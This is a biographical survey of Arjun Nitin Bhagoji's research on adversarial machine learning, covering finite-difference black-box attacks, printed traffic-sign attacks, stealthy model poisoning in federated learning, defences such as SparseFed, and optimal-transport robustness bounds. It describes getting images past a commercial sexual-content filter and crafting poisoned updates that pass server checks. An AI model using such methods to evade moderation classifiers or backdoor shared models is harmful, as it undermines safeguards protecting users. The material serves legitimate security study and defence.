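# Arjun Nitin Bhagoji: career and research in adversarial machine learning

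## Education in Madras and first attacks on image classifiers, 2010 to 2018

Arjun Nitin Bhagoji is a computer scientist who studies how machine-learning systems fail when someone tampers with their inputs or their training, and how well any system could resist such tampering. He trained as an electrical engineer in India and took his doctorate at Princeton University. Bhagoji lists these degrees and posts in his CV of January 2026:

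- 2010–2015: combined bachelor's and master's degree in electrical engineering, Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, in Chennai
- 2015–2020: PhD in electrical and computer engineering, Princeton, under Prateek Mittal
- June–September 2017: visiting student with Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley
- May–September 2018: research intern at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center
- September 2020–January 2025: University of Chicago, as a postdoctoral scholar and, from February 2023, a research scientist
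- since February 2025: assistant professor at the Centre for Machine Intelligence and Data Science, IIT Bombay

### IIT Madras

Before he turned to machine learning, Bhagoji studied at IIT Madras, where he took a minor in physics, co-wrote a 2013 conference paper on a nanosatellite mission, and wrote his thesis on quantum error correction. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which pick up errors easily. Error-correcting codes spread the information over many qubits so that engineers can detect and repair the errors.

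The thesis concerned surface codes and two-dimensional colour codes. The qubits in a surface code sit on the edges of a graph drawn on a surface. Those in a two-dimensional colour code sit on the corners of a tiling where three edges meet at every corner and the tiles can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. Surface codes have fast decoders, procedures that work out which errors have occurred, while colour codes let a computer run more kinds of operation directly on the encoded data.

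Other physicists had already shown that colour codes and surface codes are equivalent when the tiling repeats regularly. One of them, Delfosse, dropped that condition, but his map needed three surface codes. Bhagoji and Sarvepalli (2015), in *Equivalence of 2D color codes (without translational symmetry) to surface codes*, showed that any 2D colour code without boundaries maps onto exactly two copies of a single surface code, even if the tiling does not repeat regularly. Their map shrinks every tile of one colour to a point. A tiling with n corners, each holding a qubit, becomes a graph with n/2 edges, and two copies of that graph again hold n qubits. The map is reversible, so an engineer can decode the two surface codes and translate the answer back. Aloshious, Bhagoji and Sarvepalli (2018), in *On the Local Equivalence of 2D Color Codes and Surface Codes*, studied how well this decoding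 works and gave explicit circuits for the conversion.

Bhagoji moved to Princeton in 2015, started as a research assistant under Mittal in February 2016, and switched his research to machine learning security.

### Classifiers and how to attack them

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "stop sign". Most image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called parameters, are set by training. The network computes a score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct label a higher probability. A training program goes through thousands of labelled examples and adjusts the parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss.

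The same calculus works on the input. With the parameters fixed, it tells an attacker how much the loss would rise or fall if each pixel changed a little. That list of slopes is the gradient. By following it the attacker can make an adversarial example: an input altered slightly and on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number, and the usual one is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make under some stated distance. Bhagoji's black-box experiments use the L∞ distance, which caps the change to each single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.3, no pixel may move by more than 0.3. (At 0.5 an attacker could turn any picture solid grey.)

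The fast gradient sign method, a simple and popular attack, moves every pixel up or down by the full ε, depending on the sign of the gradient at that pixel. An iterative version takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and so compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Both kinds happen at test time, after training. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. One defence against test-time attacks is adversarial training, which attacks the inputs during training so that the model learns to resist them.

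### A defence by principal component analysis

Bhagoji first worked on defenses. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the directions along which a dataset varies most. They kept only those directions and trained the classifier on the reduced data.

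The reasoning is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies each direction by a weight and adds up the results. A direction along which the data barely vary can influence the sum only if its weight is large. Attackers look for large weights because a tiny change in those directions changes the sum a lot. Dropping the directions with little variation therefore removes some information from the classifier but hinders the attacker much more.

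Attackers who knew about the defence had to change the input by up to five times as much to succeed, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about 0.5 to 2% in most cases. In the abstract, Bhagoji and colleagues give the increase as two-fold. They also state that the defence lowers the attacker's success rate but does not always make it negligible.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs alone

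In the summer of 2017, Bhagoji worked at Berkeley on attacks against image classifiers. Companies that sell image recognition, such as Clarifai, return a confidence score for each label when a customer submits a picture, but they do not disclose the model's parameters. Most attacks on such "black-box" models at the time used a substitute. The attacker trained their own model, altered pictures to fool it, and hoped the same pictures would fool the real target. In *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) instead estimated the target's gradient from its outputs. The final version, *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2018.

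The method, finite differences, amounts to finding the slope of a hill by measuring the height a little to either side. Take an invented classifier with only two pixels, both at 0.50, that returns "cat" with probability 0.60 and "dog" with 0.40. The natural logarithm of 0.60/0.40 is about 0.41, which is also the gap between the two logits. The attacker wants to push that gap below zero, and sends four queries:

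| Pixel changed | Gap at 0.51 | Gap at 0.49 | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.44 | 0.38 | (0.44 − 0.38) / 0.02 = 3 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.43 | (0.39 − 0.43) / 0.02 = −2 |

The gap grows with the first pixel and shrinks with the second, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers the first pixel to 0.40 and raises the second to 0.60. If the slopes stay the same over that distance, the gap falls by 0.3 + 0.2, to −0.09, and the answer becomes "dog" without the attacker needing the model's parameters.

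The drawback is that each gradient requires two queries for every input value. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has pictures of 784 pixels, so one gradient requires 1,568 queries. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, has 3,072 values per picture and requires 6,144. An iterative attack needs a new gradient at each step, so 40 steps on MNIST take 62,720 queries for a single picture.

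The attacker can use fewer queries by picking several pixels at random, nudging them all together, and assigning each the average slope. With groups of eight, estimating an MNIST gradient takes 196 queries. Grouping also makes the estimate less accurate, as the two-pixel classifier shows. Nudging both pixels together takes two queries instead of four and returns gaps of 0.42 and 0.40, an average slope of 0.5 per pixel. The attacker then lowers both pixels, which is right for the first but wrong for the second, so the gap only drops to 0.31 and the classifier still labels the picture a cat. An iterative attack can recover from mistakes like this because it draws new random groups at each step.

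Bhagoji and colleagues also tried making small changes to the picture along principal components, which they had used in the defence. This worked better than random groups for single-step attacks, but the attacker needs a set of pictures similar to the training data.

The success rates below are for undefended networks and count any wrong label as a success. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

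| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST queries | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, every pixel | 92.9% | 1,568 | 86.0% | 6,144 |
| Single step, groups of eight | 61.5% | 196 | 66.8% | 768 |
| Iterative, every pixel | 100% | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 |
| Iterative, groups of eight | 98.4% | 8,000 | 99.0% | 7,680 |

Grouping greatly lowers the success rate of the single-step attack but barely affects the iterative one. The drop is larger when the attacker aims for a specific wrong label. In that setting, the grouped iterative attack still succeeded 97% of the time on one CIFAR-10 network, but only 73.8% of the time on the MNIST network in the table.

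The abstract calls the attacks "very effective" even against adversarial training, which fits the results for two of the three variants tested. On MNIST, the iterative attack without grouping succeeded 76.5% of the time against a network trained on single-step attacks, 96.4% against one also trained on attacks borrowed from other networks, and 11.6% against one trained on iterative attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 54.6% of the time against a network trained on iterative attacks, and that network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 79.1%, down from 92.4%. Rounding the reported probabilities to two decimal places, a much simpler defense, kept the success rate of every version of the attack to 28% or less on undefended networks, but it also gives legitimate users less precise probabilities.

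To test the attack outside the laboratory, the group chose two Clarifai models, one that flags sexual images and one for general content moderation. Bhagoji and colleagues report a success rate of 95.2% on the first model. According to their supplementary material, they collected 30 pictures, of which the model flagged 21. The first run got 16 of the 21 past the filter. They then changed the settings for the five failures and got four more through, for a total of 20. Successful attacks took 228 queries on average. The first run's rate of 76% is the fairer figure for an attacker who fixes the settings in advance, and 21 pictures is a small sample. For the moderation model, they give examples but no success rate. In one example, a photograph of a drug and a syringe went from "drug" with confidence 1.0 to "safe" with confidence 0.67 after 197 queries, though the drug was still plainly visible.

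These numbers describe networks from 2017 and 2018, tested mostly on tiny images, and do not indicate the error rate of a current system. Researchers were still studying the weakness in 2025 and 2026. Bhagoji co-wrote a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning on training models to keep up with new attacks, and lists a grant for 2026 to 2031 on the fundamental limits of robustness to altered test inputs.

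### Earlier attacks on commercial services

In his undated *Research Statement*, Bhagoji calls the 2018 paper "the first to demonstrate the impact of adversarial examples on deployed, real-world systems", which is wrong if taken literally.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had already attacked models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They trained substitute models on the services' outputs, and the hosted models then misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of the altered inputs, respectively. But the researchers had set up the hosted models on their own accounts, so no other customer depended on them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, make the same distinction between a Google service meant for training on the user's own data and Google Cloud Vision, which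 Google had already trained and which is ready to use.

That reply does not address the second case, in which the researchers also claimed to be first. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues, including Dawn Song, attacked Clarifai itself, a finished commercial product whose training data and model they did not know. They made images that misled several public networks at once and submitted them to Clarifai, which, by the researchers' own judgement, gave irrelevant labels to 76% of them.

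Finite differencing was not new either. In August 2017, while Bhagoji was still at Berkeley, Chen, Zhang and colleagues published *ZOO*, an attack that estimates gradients from a model's outputs. Bhagoji and his co-authors describe it as independent work. They report that ZOO needs about 1.5 million queries per MNIST image, 192 times as many as their own attack, but their supplement gives 770,000, which would reduce the ratio to roughly 96. Their attack would still need far fewer queries, though it produced the chosen wrong label 73.8% of the time on the MNIST network where ZOO always succeeded.

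These three earlier papers do not contradict Bhagoji's narrower claim, made in the same statement, that this was the first use of numerically estimated gradients against a deployed system. But Ilyas and colleagues used estimated gradients against Google Cloud Vision at about the same time, in work that Bhagoji's paper calls concurrent, so any lead was a matter of months at most.

### Traffic signs

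An attacker who uses a printed road sign cannot control every pixel the model receives, as they could through a web service, because distance, angle and light change the picture before it reaches the classifier. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) accounted for these changes when computing the attack. At each step, they applied random shifts of perspective, brightness and size to the picture and followed the gradient averaged over all the versions. They assumed white-box access to the classifier. They also started from images that were not traffic signs, such as company logos or a blank disc, and altered them until the model classified them as, say, stop signs.

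To test the result, they fixed printed signs to a pole and drove towards them at about 10 miles per hour with a camera behind the windscreen. In frames where a sign was detected, the classifier misclassified it as the attacker's chosen sign 95.74% of the time for altered traffic signs, 95.24% for custom designs and 56.60% for logos. The abstract's figure of "in excess of 95%" leaves out the logos, arguably the most worrying case because logos are everywhere. Each figure comes from only two printed samples. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), the full version, adds black-box tests and a sign made by lenticular printing, which shows one image to the driver and another to a camera mounted at a different angle.

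Bhagoji was also a finalist for the 2017 Bell Labs Prize, among the top nine of more than 300 teams. He connects that recognition with his separate work on the lowest error any classifier can reach under attack. His first paper deriving such limits came out in 2019.

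## Princeton research on poisoned training and the limits of robustness, 2018 to 2020

During his 2018 internship at IBM, Bhagoji worked with Supriyo Chakraborty on attacks that happen during training. Around the same time, he, Mittal and Daniel Cullina, a Princeton colleague, took up the more mathematical question of how well any classifier could do against someone who alters its inputs.

### Model poisoning

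The IBM project concerned federated learning, which trains one shared model from updates computed on many participants' devices, without collecting their data. In each round, a server sends the current parameters to some participants. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and adds the average to the shared model's parameters.

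The server has no access to the data, so it cannot easily verify that an update came from honest training. A participant can exploit this by sending corrupted updates, an attack known as model poisoning.

Averaging offers some protection by diluting each participant's update, but an attacker can cancel the dilution by scaling theirs up, because plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update. Suppose there are ten equal participants, so each update counts for a tenth, and training is nearly finished, so the nine honest participants send changes close to zero. If the attacker wants to raise a parameter by 1, an update of +1 raises it by only about 0.1 in the shared model, but an update of +10 raises it by about 1.

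In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues tested how far a single attacker could get this way. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Their main experiments had 10 participants who all took part in every round, and others had 100, with a tenth drawn at random each round. The main dataset was Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. The attacker wanted the finished model to label one particular sandal as a sneaker and to work normally otherwise. The attacker did not alter the picture of the sandal, as they would to make an adversarial example.

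The shared model's confidence in the wrong label for the one chosen picture was 63% in round 2, 93% in round 3 and 99% in round 4, while its accuracy on other pictures still reached a good level. The attack also worked on census records, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Data poisoning failed in the same setting. Even 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal in the attacker's own data had no effect, because averaging diluted the resulting update.

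An update ten times the normal size should be easy to notice, so the group gave the server two checks that standard federated learning lacks. One measures how accurate the model would be if the server applied only one participant's update. The other compares the distances between updates. The simple attack failed the accuracy check in every round. When the attacker also trained on ordinary data and kept the update close to the honest ones, the update passed in 10 of 15 rounds. A more refined version passed in almost all rounds, and its distances from the honest updates overlapped with the distances among the honest updates. It took longer to work, with a confidence of 34% in round 3 and 88% in round 4.

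Two rules for combining updates, designed to withstand malicious participants, did not stop the attack either. Krum applies only the update closest to its neighbours, and it picked the attacker's in 26 of 40 rounds. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, but the model still gave the wrong label with a confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds, even though the attacker did not scale up its updates. These rules were designed to stop attackers who want to ruin the model. An attacker who wants to plant one error in a working model sends updates that look much more like everyone else's.

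One attacker among ten participants is a large share if the system is meant for millions of phones. The attacker in the main experiments also took part in every round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) states that an error planted by a single participant may fade as later rounds of training overwrite it.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues published a similar attack first, posting *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* in July 2018, four months before Bhagoji's paper. Their attacker trains a complete corrupted model and scales it up so that it replaces the shared one in a single round. Bhagoji's attacker scales only the part of the update that plants the error, and keeps sending such updates throughout training. Bhagoji and colleagues describe the other work as "concurrent and independent", which is plausible, since his internship began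 in May. But both attacks rely on scaling to overcome the averaging of updates, so he can claim only the repeated, stealthy version as new. Bhagoji and colleagues also state that replacing the model is ineffective before training has converged, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that it works in any round, though better near the end.

Bhagoji and Mittal also contributed to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a monograph surveying the field. It has more than fifty authors, so citations to it should be counted separately from those to Bhagoji's research papers.

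### A defence: SparseFed

Bhagoji later helped design a defence, *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at the 2022 conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics. The server first clips any update that exceeds a maximum length, which removes the advantage of scaling up a malicious update. It then averages the updates but changes only the k parameters with the largest totals, and carries the rest over to later rounds. An attacker who wants to change parameters that honest participants leave alone needs large values to get into the top k, and clipping prevents large values.

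The tests were much larger than those of 2018. For three of the datasets, the group simulated 100,000 devices, each holding pictures of a single class. A hundred devices took part in each round, and 2% of all devices belonged to attackers who worked together. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, the group simulated 35,000 devices, 1,000 of them malicious. The table gives the percentage of the attackers' chosen inputs that the final model labelled as they wanted. All four defences include clipping.

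| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 44.6 | 81.4 | 100 | training failed |
| Bulyan (drops outlying updates) | 36.2 | 81.8 | 100 | training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6 | 23 | 2.2 | 2.86 |

Bulyan failed partly because the attackers all sent the same update. The distance between their updates was zero, so none looked like an outlier.

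Panda and colleagues say that SparseFed lowers test accuracy by at most 1%. In their comparison without attackers, accuracy was 90.0% with no defence, 88.0% with clipping alone and 87.0% with SparseFed at k = 50,000, so the claim holds relative to clipping. But they report using k = 1,000 for every dataset except FEMNIST, and at that setting accuracy fell to 79.8%. The low attack rates and the small loss of accuracy may therefore come from different settings.

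They also prove a limit on how far poisoning can push the final model away from the one that honest training would have produced. For ordinary federated learning the limit is

Λ(1 + dc)^Λ ρ,

where d is the number of parameters, ρ the most an attacker can add per round, Λ the sum of all the step sizes, and c a measure of how strongly a change in the model alters the next update. Poisoning compounds because a slightly wrong model leads honest participants to compute slightly wrong updates. SparseFed replaces d with 2k and adds a term for the parameters left out. With 7 million parameters and k = 1,000, that makes d 3,500 times smaller. The limit is still very loose. With c = ¼, the value the group derives for a one-layer network, the bracket comes to 501, and the formula raises it to the power Λ. It helps to explain why changing fewer parameters is safer, but it does not give a practical guarantee.

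### How much data a robust classifier needs

The first theoretical paper with Cullina is about how much training data a learner needs. In the standard setting, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner sees random labelled examples and picks a classifier from a fixed family, such as all straight-line boundaries. The goal is an error that is, with high probability, close to the lowest in the family.

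A more flexible family needs more examples. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in every way. For instance, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of lines in a plane is therefore 3, and that of flat boundaries in d dimensions is d + 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) recounts that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to this dimension.

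Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, extended the idea to classifiers under attack. Because an attacker can push any point near the boundary across it, they treat the classifier as always wrong there, which turns a linear boundary into a band. Their adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled points on which the family, with its boundaries thickened this way, can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If this dimension is finite, the learner can get close to the family's lowest robust error by minimising the error under attack on the training examples. They also give an upper limit on how many examples this takes.

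Cullina and colleagues prove that the adversarial VC dimension of linear classifiers on d input features is still d + 1 under all the usual distances, whatever the attacker's budget. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, it is 785 with or without an attacker. The attacker can still raise the lowest achievable error, but the standard guarantee on how much data it takes to get near that error does not get worse. For some other families of classifiers, they construct examples in which the attacker makes the dimension larger or smaller by any amount.

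Schmidt and colleagues had left the linear case open, but had shown that for certain bell-shaped distributions, robust learning takes far more data than ordinary learning. This is compatible with the PAC result because PAC guarantees cover the hardest possible distribution. On an easier one, ordinary learning can succeed with far fewer examples than the guarantee allows for, so an attacker can raise the number needed without exceeding the guarantee.

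Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that a finite adversarial VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. They built a family of classifiers with an ordinary VC dimension of at most 1. A learner restricted to that family cannot be sure of finding a robust classifier, even though one exists, however much data it has. But if the learner may return a classifier from outside the family, a finite ordinary VC dimension is always enough. Their method sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in that dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) shows that the number grows only linearly for bagging, which trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their votes.

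### The lowest error any classifier can reach

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019), presented at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS), derives the exact optimal robust loss for two classes. This is the lowest error any classifier can reach on a given data distribution against an attacker with a given budget. More training data cannot help a learner beat this limit, which the 2018 paper did not calculate.

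Suppose the two classes are equally likely, and take a point x from the first and a point y from the second. If the attacker can turn both into the same input, the classifier has to give that input a single label, so it gets at most one of the two right. With a budget of ε this happens when x and y are at most 2ε apart, since each can move ε towards the other. Give such a pair a cost of 0, and any other pair a cost of 1. Count a point as 1 if the classifier labels it correctly whatever the attacker does, and as 0 otherwise. Then for every classifier and every pair,

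count(x) + count(y) ≤ 1 + cost(x, y).

Now match all the probability in the first class with all the probability in the second, in any way at all, and average this inequality over the matched pairs. The left side becomes the accuracy on the first class plus the accuracy on the second, which is twice the overall accuracy. The error is therefore at least ½(1 − average cost). Every matching gives a valid bound, and the cheapest one gives the strongest. Finding the cheapest way to match one distribution to another is the subject of optimal transport. If C is the lowest average cost, then

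optimal robust loss ≥ ½(1 − C).

The harder part of the proof shows that some classifier reaches this bound, so the two sides are equal. Bhagoji and colleagues use Kantorovich duality, a standard theorem that turns the search for the lowest-cost matching into a search for two functions that separate the classes as far as the costs allow. They show that, when the costs are 0 and 1, these functions need only take the values 0 and 1, and that any such pair yields a classifier.

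In a simple example, the first class lies at 0 and 4 on a line and the second at 1 and 10, all four points are equally likely, and the attacker's budget is 0.6. The attacker can make two points coincide if they are at most 1.2 apart, so only 0 and 1 can coincide. Matching 0 with 1 has a cost of 0 and matching 4 with 10 has a cost of 1, for an average of ½. The only other pairing, 0 with 10 and 4 with 1, has an average cost of 1. So C = ½, and the optimal robust loss is ½(1 − ½) = ¼. A classifier that assigns everything between 2.5 and 7 to the first class and everything else to the second achieves this loss, because it misclassifies only the point at 0. Without an attacker, a classifier could separate the two classes without error.

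The paper also works out the case of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes with the same spread and opposite means, where a linear classifier is optimal. In one dimension, with means at 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest possible error is about 2.3% without an attacker. An attacker with a budget of 1 in effect moves each mean one unit closer to the boundary, which raises the lowest error to about 15.9%.

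When data has many dimensions, the best classifier can change with the attacker's budget. Suppose the attacker may move every feature by up to 0.3. A feature whose class means are 0.2 and −0.2 is useless under attack, since the attacker can shift both classes until they coincide. Using that feature still improves accuracy on unaltered data but makes the classifier less robust, so a developer has to choose between accuracy and robustness.

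### The bound on real images

To apply the theorem to images, the group took 2,000 training pictures from each of two classes and measured the distance between every pair from opposite classes. They marked the pairs that an attacker could make coincide, then computed the one-to-one matching that included the most marked pairs. The classes were the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They limited the attacker's changes by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

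They then compared the bound with the error of adversarially trained networks. The networks did worse than the bound on all three datasets, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped working altogether above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the bound leaves the most room for a robust classifier on CIFAR-10, where it reaches 50%, the error of a coin toss, only at a much larger budget than on the other two datasets.

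Both numbers come from the same training pictures, so a failure to generalise to new ones does not fully explain the gap. The gap may be an underestimate, since a stronger attack could raise the networks' error. But the bound covers every possible classifier, including one that memorises the 4,000 pictures, and a low value does not mean that anyone knows how to train a network that reaches it.

When distance is measured with L∞, as in the black-box experiments, the bound is almost always zero until the budget reaches 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture grey. The bound is therefore of little use for judging a defence at smaller budgets.

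In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (2019), Pydi and Jog reached the same formula, ½(1 − C), with a simpler proof. Their paper is dated December 2019, the month of the NeurIPS conference, but it cites Bhagoji's as the closest earlier work, so he has priority. His group's Gaussian result covers correlated features and more kinds of attacker, while Pydi and Jog also solve one-dimensional cases in which the two classes have different spreads or are not Gaussian.

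Pydi and Jog also point out that, on a finite set of pictures, the formula can give a bound of zero even when the true distributions overlap, because the samples are far apart. They put Bhagoji's bound for CIFAR-10 at zero for an L2 budget of 3, twice the level at which adversarial training had failed. When they spread random noise around each picture, the bound at that budget rose to 25%. The noise had a standard deviation of half the average distance between pictures of opposite classes, so the 25% applies to much blurrier data than the original photographs.

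Both papers cover only problems with two classes. At Chicago, Bhagoji studied problems with more classes, using graphs of the points that an attacker can make coincide.

### Doctoral thesis

Bhagoji completed his PhD in 2020 with the thesis *The Role of Data Geometry in Adversarial Machine Learning*. A FutureMakers Fellowship from Siemens supported him during the work on optimal transport. In his 2026 CV, he lists himself as a finalist for the Bede Liu Best Dissertation Award of Princeton's electrical and computer engineering department, though he had earlier described himself as the runner-up.

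## University of Chicago, 2020 to January 2025

Bhagoji worked with Ben Zhao and Nick Feamster in both of his posts in the University of Chicago's computer science department, according to his home page at the time. Haitao Zheng co-wrote many of the security papers from these years.

He also kept working with Mittal and Cullina, who was by then at Pennsylvania State University, on the lowest loss any classifier can reach under attack. Bhagoji lists a $150,000 grant from the C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute for research on these limits in 2022 and 2023.

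### A bound for the loss that networks train on

The 2019 theorem bounds the error rate, but networks do not train on the error rate because it changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. They usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln q when the network gives the correct label a probability of q. The loss is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 4.6 when q is 0.01. This difference between the two quantities might alone explain why adversarially trained networks missed the 2019 bound.

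In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) worked out the lowest cross-entropy loss that any classifier can reach on a two-class dataset under attack. They started from a conflict graph, which links data points of different classes that an attacker can turn into the same input. The marked pairs of pictures in the 2019 paper were the links of such a graph.

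For each point v, let q(v) be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, whatever the attacker does to the point. If a link joins u and v, the attacker can turn both into one input, and there the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1. So for every link,

q(u) + q(v) ≤ 1.

The group proves that for any set of values between 0 and 1 that satisfies this inequality for every link, some classifier achieves those values. The lowest possible loss is therefore the smallest average of −ln q(v) that the inequalities allow.

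In the earlier example, one class is at 0 and 4, the other is at 1 and 10, and the budget is 0.6, so the only link joins 0 and 1. The classifier with the lowest cross-entropy loss gives the correct class a probability of 1 for the points at 4 and 10 and ½ for each of the linked points. Its loss is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. The classifier with the lowest error rate misclassified the point at 0. Giving that point's correct class a probability of 0 would make the cross-entropy loss infinite, since −ln 0 is infinite.

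General-purpose software can solve this kind of problem, but slowly. The group's algorithm begins by guessing a single probability for each class, equal to that class's share of the data. It then solves a simpler problem that either confirms the guess or splits the points into two groups, and repeats the procedure within each group. In the example, it starts with ½ for all four points, then splits off the points at 4 and 10, which conflict with no other points. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm ran up to 3,000 times faster than the general-purpose solver, which exceeded the 10,000-second limit at every budget above 5.6.

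The group ran its experiments on classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class, and limited the attacker by L2 distance. The bound stays at zero up to an L2 budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. It can never exceed ln 2, the loss of a classifier that always gives each label a probability of 50%.

They then trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, and attacked it. The losses below are for the Fashion-MNIST training pictures.

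| Training method | Budget 4.6 | Budget 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.349 | 0.451 |
| Adversarial training with soft labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.305 | 0.401 |

Soft labels replace the usual target of 100% for the correct class with the optimal classifier's probabilities. At large budgets, the optimal classifier sometimes gives the wrong class a higher probability, so the group set a minimum probability for the correct class. Soft labels closed roughly half of the gap at the smaller budget and almost two-thirds at the larger.

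The networks came much closer to the bound on cross-entropy than on the error rate. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the two losses explains only part of the gap found in 2019, since some gap remains even for cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises.

CIFAR-10 was harder. At a budget of 1, adversarial training reduced the loss on the training pictures to zero, matching the bound, but the network classified only just over 50% of new pictures correctly under attack. The network failed to generalise, which a bound computed from training pictures cannot explain. At a budget of 2, accuracy on new pictures fell below the 50% expected from guessing, although the bound was still zero.

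The bound also rises as the sample grows, because more pictures come into conflict. The group could calculate the true limit for artificial Gaussian data. The sample-based bound was close to that limit in two dimensions but well below it in 100, and photographs have thousands of dimensions.

### More than two classes

With three classes, a graph of pairs is no longer enough. For example, three equally likely classes might each have one point at a corner of a triangle with sides of length 1. Any two points can be moved to the same place if the budget is at least 0.5, but moving all three to the same place requires a budget of about 0.58, the distance from each corner to the centre.

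At a budget of 0.55, then, any two of the points can collide, but the three cannot all collide at once. Each pair of q values adds up to at most 1. Adding the three inequalities counts every point twice, so the three values sum to at most 1½, their average is at most ½, and the loss is at least ½. A randomised classifier achieves this loss by choosing between two corners' labels with equal probability when an input lies within reach of both. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can get only one of the three points right, so its loss is ⅔.

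At a budget of 0.6, all three points can become the same input, so the three q values sum to at most 1. The lowest possible loss rises to ⅔, and randomising no longer helps, because always predicting one class achieves this loss too. The graph of pairs is identical in both cases.

In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) therefore use a conflict hypergraph, whose links can join more than two points. A link joins any group of points from different classes that fits inside a ball whose radius is the budget. The q values in each group add up to at most 1, and a standard linear-program solver finds the values with the highest average. The researchers note that with only two classes, randomising never lowers the best possible loss. Their printed formulas for the three-point example give the accuracy, ½ or ⅓, which they mislabel as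 the loss.

The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2023. The group computed the exact optimum for three classes at a time. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST it was:

| L2 budget | Lowest error, full training set | Lowest error, 1,000 pictures per class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% |
| 4 | not given | 40.8% |

Trained networks did far worse than the optimal classifier. On three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), a strong form of adversarial training called TRADES could not get the error much below 60% at a budget where the optimum was close to zero. Random guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. Leaving out the pictures that even the optimal classifier could not reliably get right raised the error from 57% to 64%.

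The exact calculation was infeasible with all ten classes because it needs every group of up to ten pictures that can be perturbed into the same input. The researchers instead left out the larger groups. Each group adds a constraint on the classifier, so leaving some out can only make its task easier, and the result is still a valid lower bound. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and almost three hours with triples. With groups of four, it had not finished after a day.

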